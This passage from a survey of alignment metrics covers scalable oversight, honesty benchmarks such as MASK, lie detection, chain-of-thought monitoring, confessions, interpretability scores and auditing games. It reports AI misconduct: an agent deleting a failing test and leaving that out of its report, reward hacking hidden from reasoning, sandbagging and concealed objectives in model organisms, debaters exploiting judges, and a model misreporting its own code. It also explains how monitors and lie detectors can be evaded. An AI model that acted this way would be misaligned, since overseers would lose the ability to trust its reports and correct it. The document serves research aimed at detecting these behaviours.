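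The student's hidden knowledge may also be unusually easy to bring out in these tests, because the model has already seen many online discussions in which people answer questions like those in the language tasks well. It would not have seen such answers to questions that only a superhuman system could solve, because nobody has written them down.

PGR also can't be calculated on the tasks that matter most, because the ceiling model is trained on correct answers and all three scores are measured against them. Researchers can measure PGR only on tasks that already have correct answers, where they don't need the method, and have to hope that it works on the rest. Cotra argues that if the same techniques help people at many levels of ability, in many subjects, there is no particular reason for them to stop working just as models overtake the best experts. This expectation is reasonable for models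 slightly beyond human ability but weaker for models far beyond it, and it assumes that models don't begin to deceive their supervisors.

Finally, the tests consist almost entirely of crisp tasks, such as multiple-choice questions. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike names PGR as the measure that shows progress on scalable oversight. But he reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its oversight research concentrated on them for much of 2025. He doesn't know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a supervisor reason can't improve the results.

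If Leike is right, the lack of progress is due more to the test sets than to the methods. People can label a fuzzy task cheaply when a quick impression is enough, but careful argument helps least on those tasks. Tasks that need careful argument are expensive to label, and experts may disagree about the labels.

### A partial metric and a better test

Researchers can partly measure progress on scalable oversight by testing methods on questions with known answers, which provide ground truth that doesn't depend on the method. The tests are safe because they can use weak models, and grading costs much less when models act as supervisors than when people do. For questions with clear-cut answers, the score tracks how well the method works in real use, at least when the test supervisor resembles the eventual one. There is little evidence that it does so for questions without clear-cut answers.

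Researchers also know little about how the scores behave under hard optimisation, since most debate experiments prompt models to argue rather than train them to win. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trained the models. In one, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task as intended) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

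The UK AI Security Institute, in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, describes several tests that would be closer to the real problem. One would collect questions on which a dishonest debater can use obfuscated arguments, whose errors an honest opponent can't efficiently locate. Another would hide some of a model's actions from its judge. The institute also wants realistic problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or even do worse. On most current tests, a score can rise just because models have become more capable, which makes it hard to tell whether an oversight method has improved.

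The hardest item on the institute's list is a test of research advice, where there is no single correct answer. Leike's guess suggests choosing questions that experts answer better after long thought than at first glance. Experts would have to do that thinking for every question, as in Cotra's original proposal. A supervisor with much less time or knowledge would then try to reach the same judgements with a model's help.

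## Honesty

Supervisors who cannot check a model's work may have to rely on the model's own account of it. Researchers often call tests of such accounts honesty tests, but these tests measure four different properties. A statement is true if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the model believes. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and candid if it discloses its own conduct, including anything its users would object to.

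Suppose a coding agent is repairing a program and one test keeps failing. The agent deletes the test and reports that it is 95 percent sure the program now works. The test was in fact faulty and the program does work, so the report is true. It is still dishonest if the agent thought the test had found a real fault, and it is not candid, because it leaves out the deletion. One report can't show whether the agent is calibrated, but if only 70 percent of the programs it is 95 percent sure about work, it is overconfident.

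| Target | Question in the example | What a grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Does the program work? | An answer key |
| Calibration | Do 95 percent of such programs work? | An answer key and many stated probabilities |
| Honesty | Did the agent believe that the program works? | Evidence of the agent's belief |
| Candour | Did the agent mention the deleted test? | A separate record of what the agent did |

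### Truth and calibration

Truthfulness is the easiest part of honesty to grade, because researchers can ask questions with settled answers. TruthfulQA, a test from 2022, measures how often models repeat plausible misinformation. At first, larger models did worse on it because they had picked up more popular misconceptions, but even larger models later did better.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often present accuracy scores as evidence of honesty. In 2023, for example, Anthropic defined its honesty evaluations as testing whether models give accurate and factual information. A model can improve on such a test by learning more facts, without becoming less willing to lie. The share of correct answers is still a credible measure of truth for questions with settled answers, provided the model has not seen the questions before.

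A calibration test also needs the model to state a probability for each answer. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared error of these probabilities:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the stated probability that answer *i* is right, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Expected calibration error (ECE) instead sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence, *c*ₖ, with its accuracy, *a*ₖ:

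ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|,

where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in the group.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90 percent sure of five answers and gets four right, and 60 percent sure of the other five and gets two right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, and its Brier score is 0.225. If it had said 60 percent every time, its ECE would be zero, since six of the ten answers are right. But its Brier score would be worse, at 0.24, because its confidence would no longer help tell right answers from wrong ones.

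The Brier score also remains a good measure when a model is optimised for it. If a model states confidence *p* in an answer that has probability *q* of being right, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when the model states the true probability (*p* = *q*). However, a model that chooses its own answers could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero, so developers also have to reward accuracy.

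Many training rewards give a model no incentive to express doubt. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing never lowers the model's score. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when training on automatically checked answers teaches a model to make claims it can't support, and offers a way to test a reward for this problem before training starts. The experiments used small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics, so the method may not work for larger models or open-ended questions.

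Calibration has a credible metric when there is an answer key and the model gives its confidence as a number. When the model answers in ordinary prose, a judge has to decide how much confidence a word like "probably" expresses. Good calibration on exam questions also does not guarantee good calibration on questions that nobody can yet answer.

### How MASK measures lying

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a benchmark designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. They keep 500 of the 1,500 examples private to check for overfitting. Most examples concern a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent). The test has three steps.

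1. The model responds to a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to say something false. It might have to write a speech for a politician who claims to have almost ended poverty. The researchers also ask about the same proposition three times in a neutral way, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no.
2. A judge model reads each response and records what it asserts about the proposition, if anything. "Some people say" does not count as an assertion.
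3. An ordinary program compares the records. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answers, and it is inaccurate if its neutral answers contradict the known truth.

Ren and colleagues split the work this way because a judge model was unreliable when they asked it directly whether a statement matched a belief. They do not count a model as lying if it evades the question under pressure or gives inconsistent answers when asked neutrally.

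*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK. Some prompts ask the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods or stand by a falsehood it has already told. Others give the model the facts privately and encourage it to tell the user something else. For these prompts, there is no need to ask the model what it believes.

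Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 percent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Grok 2 in 63.0 percent. No model whose results they show was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of examples, because models often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Simply telling two small Llama 2 models to be honest raised their honesty scores by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points.

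Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the decline in honesty, because MASK can detect a lie only when a model's neutral answers are consistent, and larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often. Even so, a developer who used accuracy as a proxy for honesty would have expected honesty to increase with computing power.

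The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so a model that evades every question gets a perfect score, just as a chatbot that refuses every request gets a perfect jailbreak score. Anyone who optimises for the honesty score also needs to track how often the model evades questions.

### Whether a neutral answer reveals a belief

MASK assumes that a model says what it believes when nobody is pressing it to lie. To test this, Ren and colleagues followed GPT-4o's statements with a question meant to remove the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its role. Its replies agreed with MASK's verdict in 83.6 percent of the cases that MASK had classed as honest or as lies. This evidence is useful but not independent, because it also relies on what the model says when the pressure is off. The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched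 the automatic verdict 86.4 percent of the time. This measures how well the judge model reads the answers, but doesn't test whether the answers reveal beliefs.

The assumption fails if a model also has a reason to lie in reply to a neutral question. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to believe that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked a neutral, direct question about the user's gender, the model replies that it has no information, but when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reveals its belief by writing "je suis allée", the form a woman would use. Even if MASK's indirect questions exposed this contradiction, MASK would record that the model had no consistent belief, and therefore that it had not lied.

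The pressure prompt can also cause errors. Cooney and colleagues note that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the role's false beliefs. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this by excluding obvious role play and prompts that claim new evidence. They did not check whether the model intended to mislead, because they consider that intent built into the situations. A model that writes a misleading press statement on request therefore counts as lying, even if the user who asked for it knows the truth.

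These problems matter more once people optimise for the score, and researchers have already set AI agents to raise it. Training can make a model's statements under pressure match its neutral answers, but it can also change the neutral answers to match the statements made under pressure, so that the model repeats the same falsehood everywhere. MASK's accuracy score would reveal this for facts such as the poverty rate, but not for a model's beliefs about its own aims, because nobody has an answer key for those.

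### Models trained to lie

Researchers can also make a model lie and test whether a detector finds the lies. The easiest way is to instruct the model to lie about something it knows. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts of this kind from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The study also scores its detectors on other types of lie, since a detector may have learned to recognise only the type it was trained on.

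A model that lies because of its training is closer to what safety researchers fear, but it is harder to produce. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim or may produce the words by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One earlier model, meant to believe that its user was female, assumed a male user 23 percent of the time. Detectors may have scored badly on such models because the models were not lying.

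Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own, which reason openly about a hidden belief and then deny it in their replies. One type deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English, and another invents academic citations. The researchers removed any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested some models on new tasks where the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. The models with a secret belief about gender acted on it in 60 or 78 percent of cases, depending on the base model, and the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new questions.

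Each lie detector's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest replies it correctly passed. Guessing would score 0.5. The table shows median scores for three detectors, first on base models instructed to lie about trivia and then on the same models after the training.

| Detector | What it uses | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
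| Apollo probe | Activity inside the network during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activity inside the network as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Across 31 models of very different sizes, detectors worked better on instructed lies when the model was more capable. The drop on trained lies shows that this result may be weak evidence about a model that has learned to deceive. Some of the drop comes from the threshold the detectors use to separate lies from honest replies. The Apollo probe classified replies at close to chance, but it still scored a random lie higher than a random honest reply about 75 percent of the time. An error in setting the threshold can also inflate a result. An earlier study reported that such a probe caught at least 96 percent of lies with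 1 percent false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the study's code, and the figure fell to 73.2 percent after they corrected it.

The best detector was a judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the models' written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy on trained lies was 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. This kind of selection is hard to avoid, because researchers can't prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says unless they can already detect the lie somehow. A test therefore can't include lies that no method can find. No one trained these models to evade the detectors, either.

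Honesty therefore has only a partial metric. MASK and the lie-detection tests can help researchers compare methods, but neither can establish what a model believes if it conceals that belief in every setting. Getting a model to report what it knows is a general problem that theorists call "eliciting latent knowledge." Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could be one useful auditing tool among several, but they consider it well out of reach to show with 95 percent confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

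### The Gemini 4 reasoning penalty

A judge that reads a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what it is doing, and training can discourage this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacking) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that did not contribute to any model Google released. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the 26 percent increase applies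 to the hacks themselves, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This is a clear case of causal Goodhart, because penalising the reasoning made it a worse guide to the model's conduct. It is only one small run, but Dragan and Popa present it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

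Some models may be able to hide their conduct without such a penalty. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a forum thread that quotes Google's figures, Cheng (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because no test for this ability existed yet.

### Training models to admit misconduct

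The Gemini penalty discouraged a model from mentioning a shortcut, and OpenAI has tried to remove that disincentive. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a confession as a second output, separate from the main answer. The main answer earns its usual reward, and the confession is rewarded only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so and keep whatever it gained from the misconduct.

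OpenAI tested this on a version of GPT-5. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports 12 evaluations, including one that asked for the impossible: a script that would run in essentially no time. In 11 of the 12, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. That is better than no admission at all, but a user could not take the absence of a confession as proof that the model had behaved well.

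The training also depends on a reward model that grades each confession for completeness and accuracy. If the reward model misses a hack, it can reward a confession that leaves the hack out. Researchers can reduce this risk by training on misconduct that is easy to verify and checking whether the model also admits to other kinds. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden aims. It also proposes training a separate honest persona that is switched off while the model produces its main answer, so that the training can't change the model's ordinary behaviour.

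Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, taught agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehave. For GPT-4.1, the rate of undetected successful attacks fell from 56 to 6 percent. The method did better than monitoring by a separate model of similar ability across 15 environments unlike those used in training. The researchers had instructed the agents to misbehave during training, but the agents also reported misbehaviour nobody had asked for.

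Researchers can also partly measure candour by counting how often a model admits to misconduct that they planted or can verify. But if they missed the misconduct, a model that hides it looks the same to them as one that behaved well.

People may doubt a grader even when it correctly detects misconduct. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports tentative results from a benchmark that tempts agents to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, far less often than other models. When the graders marked runs as cheating, the model's accounts of them were so plausible that peralice first suspected bugs in the graders. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, and that the difference changed what its solutions did.

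## Interpretability

When a model's account of itself may be false, researchers can also look inside the network. They can read all its weights and record all its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. But reading billions of numbers isn't enough to understand the network. Interpretability researchers want an accurate and useful account of how a network produces its behaviour.

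An explanation of what a trained network computes has no obvious answer key. Nobody designed the network's computations, so nobody can look up what a given part is for. The same computation can also have correct descriptions at several levels of detail, and the best level depends on how the description will be used. Researchers therefore score properties they expect a good explanation to have, such as predicting what happens when someone changes part of the network.

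### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is something a network represents, such as legal terminology. A circuit is a group of connected features or neurons that carries out part of a computation. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which makes networks harder to interpret than they would be if each neuron represented one feature. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

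The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Each feature is then a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. The activations of a layer with *n* neurons form a list of *n* numbers, *x*, which is approximately

*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ,

where each *f* is the direction of a feature, each *a* is its strength, and *m* is much larger than *n*. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero.

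A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these features. Its encoder turns *x* into a long list of strengths, *z*, one for each candidate feature, or latent. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *x̂*. The standard training method minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second keeps most latents inactive, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each latent will then match one of the network's own features. They can't check this by hand, because a sparse autoencoder for one layer of a small language model can have more than 70,000 latents.

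### Reconstruction and sparsity

The simplest score compares the reconstruction with the original activations. Explained variance is

1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²),

where *x̄* is the average activation. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than always giving the average. Researchers report it together with the number of latents active at once, since an autoencoder that may use all its latents can reconstruct almost anything.

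This score takes no human effort, but an autoencoder can do well on it with the wrong features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them for each example. They then trained four types of autoencoder with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real networks, all four types reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Missing a rare feature adds little to the average error, but that feature could be the one a safety researcher is looking for.

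Another version of the score measures how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Researchers often report this as "loss recovered", which compares the increase in prediction error with the increase caused by replacing the activations with zeros. If the error is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros, the autoencoder has recovered 95 percent of the loss. This percentage can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because a model with a whole layer set to zero barely works. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from general scaling trends.

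### Explanation scores

Researchers also grade written explanations of the latents, because a reconstruction score doesn't show whether a person can understand them. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A second model then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other text.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to score the prediction. In simulation scoring, the second model predicts how strongly each word activates the latent, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use detection or fuzzing instead. In detection, the model picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges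 whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent.

These scores have a ground truth, because the latent's activity doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. But the scores do depend on which passages are used for testing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture that included the most strongly activating ones. A description can fit a latent's strongest responses but miss many of its weaker ones. Even a description that perfectly predicted when a latent is active wouldn't show that the network uses it for anything.

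### Interventions

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the feature and see how the model's output changes. A test called RAVEL does this with facts. The model reads a sentence about Paris, and the researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its other answers, such as that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

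Researchers use similar experiments to trace the causes of misconduct. OpenAI compared a model's misaligned and aligned responses and selected the 100 latents whose contributions differed most. Many of these were linked to words such as "fraudulent" or "hacker". To test whether the latents caused the misconduct, the researchers suppressed individual ones in the misaligned model or strengthened them in another model. The results are better evidence than a suggestive label, because the model's response to these changes does not depend on the label.

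An account can pass such tests and still be wrong about how the network works. Different accounts may predict the same response to the changes tested, and a change may put the network into a state that no real input would produce.

### Mechanisms known in advance

Researchers can get an answer key by building the mechanism themselves. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. An interpretability method can then be tested on whether it finds the program, or at least the parts of the network that carry it out. These weights are much tidier than trained weights, so a method may succeed on them and fail on a real model. InterpBench is a little more realistic because it trains networks to follow a chosen circuit. MIB, a benchmark from 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models and tests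 whether methods can find the circuit for a task or the place where the model stores a particular variable. For these models, the answer key depends partly on researchers' ideas about how the model does the task.

A simpler test is possible when a question has a known intermediate step. A model that works out the capital of the country where the Nile ends will probably represent Egypt before answering Cairo. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use intermediate steps to evaluate the J++ lens, a tool that translates a model's activations into words. The J++ lens found the model's intermediate steps more reliably than two earlier versions did. But finding one step is much easier than explaining the whole calculation.

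### Usefulness on another task

Another approach is to test whether a tool helps with a task that has its own score. SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes one called sparse probing. Researchers find the single latent that best separates, say, positive reviews from negative ones, then measure how accurately a simple classifier can sort new reviews using only that latent, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

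Another such task is steering, which means changing a model's activations to make its output express a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025) compares steering methods and reports that even simple baselines, such as asking for the concept in the prompt, outperform sparse autoencoders.

The result depended partly on how researchers chose the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled them with a supervised method, and their autoencoders came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small number of extra weights. So the autoencoders contained more useful directions than the first test suggested. But part of the appeal of autoencoders is that they might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, and supervision gives that up.

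### Tests on random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain whose activity was related to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, since several of its main methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

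Saliency maps, an early interpretability method, are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and found that the maps from some popular methods barely changed. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, so they looked sensible but revealed almost nothing about what the network had learned.

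Heap and colleagues ran the same kind of test on sparse autoencoders. They randomised the weights of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, trained autoencoders on the models' activations, and had a language model explain 100 latents from each. In the larger models, the explanation scores were similar for trained and random networks. As a check, they fed a trained model random noise in place of words, and the scores fell to about chance.

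A likely reason is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input text. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The trained networks contained more abstract features, but abstractness did not count toward the explanation score.

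Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random. In their most successful version, the latent directions started out random and each could move only about 37 degrees during training.

| Score | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
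| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a latent can move a long way towards a real feature within the 37-degree limit, so this autoencoder could still learn a good deal. When the directions were completely fixed, explained variance dropped to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Sparse probing remained just as good in one comparison, probably because some of the tens of thousands of random latents will match any given concept by chance. Probing therefore provides the weakest evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

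These controls do less to undermine probing and editing as measures of usefulness. A random latent that sorts reviews correctly is useful for sorting reviews, but its success is not evidence of how the model works.

### Estimating behaviour from weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, has tried to make full understanding of a network gradable. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of its performance, deduced from its weights. Running the network on random inputs can also predict its performance but doesn't explain it, much as AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape without explaining how it folds.

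One of the two ways ARC scores estimates made from a network's weights is to compare their squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. For example, if a network is right 95.3 percent of the time, the accuracy measured on 1,000 random inputs will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points. An estimate from the weights should be at least as accurate, using no more computation than those 1,000 runs.

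The other method, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much the explanation leaves to coincidence. Every fact the explanation takes from the weights adds to the total (one bit for a fact as likely as a coin toss), as does any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. A long list of special cases therefore doesn't count as understanding, even if it predicts the accuracy perfectly.

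AlgZoo is a collection of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, for testing such explanations. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. One of these has 10 parameters and receives two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. In an ideal version, one neuron ends up holding *x*₁ − *x*₀ if that is positive and the other holds *x*₀ − *x*₁ if that is positive, so the active neuron shows which number is smaller.

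For some inputs, the trained network weights the two numbers equally only to within about one part in 2¹¹, so it should fail on about one input in 13,000 (2π × 2¹¹). The measured error rate is very close to this, and finding it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise, 22 of them from the near-equality of the weights. ARC thinks this amount plausibly matches the optimisation that produced the network, and so counts the network as fully understood.

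The method quickly becomes harder to apply as networks grow. ARC more or less understands a network with 32 parameters that handles three numbers, and its estimate of the network's accuracy roughly matches sampling. It could not do this for a network with 432 parameters that handles ten numbers. The researchers worked out approximately what 5 of this network's 16 hidden neurons compute. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. They used the same idea to build a larger network by hand that is 99 percent accurate, compared with 95.3 percent for the trained one. But they could not account for the other neurons or for the errors in their approximations, so they had no good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Short descriptions of the five neurons might do well on an explanation score, but ARC's score shows how much they leave out.

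ARC has issued a public challenge to match sampling on this network. A grader can add random noise to the weights many times and measure how far the entry's estimates are from each altered network's accuracy. This takes little compute, and the ground truth is exact. A person still has to confirm that the entry gets its estimates by analyzing the weights, because a program that ran the network on random inputs would also pass.

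ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that the group will use such explanations to detect and address misalignment, and calls the plan an ambitious bet. ARC also says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach, because it is looking for algorithms that produce good estimates. A person may not be able to follow the resulting explanation.

### Whether single neurons are readable

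Some researchers think large models are much easier to understand than this suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition, and that a neuron's seemingly unrelated jobs are often offshoots of one job. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7 percent of neurons in a language model as interpretable. From preliminary audits of the more recent Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and that only 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

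If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need sparse autoencoders. But the percentage depends on how broadly they define a job and how many of a neuron's weak responses they count. For this reason, Cammarata warns against optimising a single "cleanliness" score. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but points out that interpretability was meant to explain and predict new behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron's activity on familiar text may not do that. Labelling neurons is also only part of the task, as ARC found with its 432-parameter network.

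No metric yet measures how well researchers understand a large language model. Existing scores measure compression, how easily people can describe a latent, or the effects of particular changes, and an explanation can score well on all of these while missing most of the computation. ARC's scores partly measure understanding of very small networks, but they set a standard that researchers can rarely meet.

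### The change of priorities in 2026

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and demand for practical tools has grown. Models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Reading its written reasoning may not be enough, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

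Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) says the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would measure its progress by empirical feedback. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, proposes basing the work on proxy tasks that researchers can test on current models. Both teams now judge a tool more by whether it helps with a practical problem than by how well it decomposes a network. Anthropic's team made the change partly out of urgency, so the change doesn't show that the team considers full understanding impossible or the older scores worthless.

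Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders combines the two kinds of score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards only the reconstruction and doesn't directly encourage true or readable descriptions, so the researchers evaluated the descriptions separately. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation, and helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. When a description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had detected that it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this, the researchers used independent methods to check.

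Researchers can partly measure how useful an interpretability tool is by comparing it with simpler alternatives on tasks with known answers, as *AxBench* does. They can run these tests safely on current models. However, a tool that succeeds on one task may fail on another, and a tool that finds a planted flaw may miss one that arose on its own. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

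## Audits for hidden aims and unwanted behaviour

An alignment audit is a search for unwanted behaviour or aims in a model, usually done before a company releases it. Auditors may talk to the model, search its training data or examine its activations with interpretability tools. If they find nothing, they have no answer key to check whether the model is fine or they missed something.

Researchers can create an answer key for an audit by planting a flaw in a model themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains the flaw into the model, and another team has to find it without being told what it is. The first team can then grade the second team's answer. Researchers call a deliberately flawed model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

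### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams audited a model with a planted flaw, the aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit errors it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly give them high scores, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general aim. At first it readily admitted to this aim, so they also trained it never to admit it.

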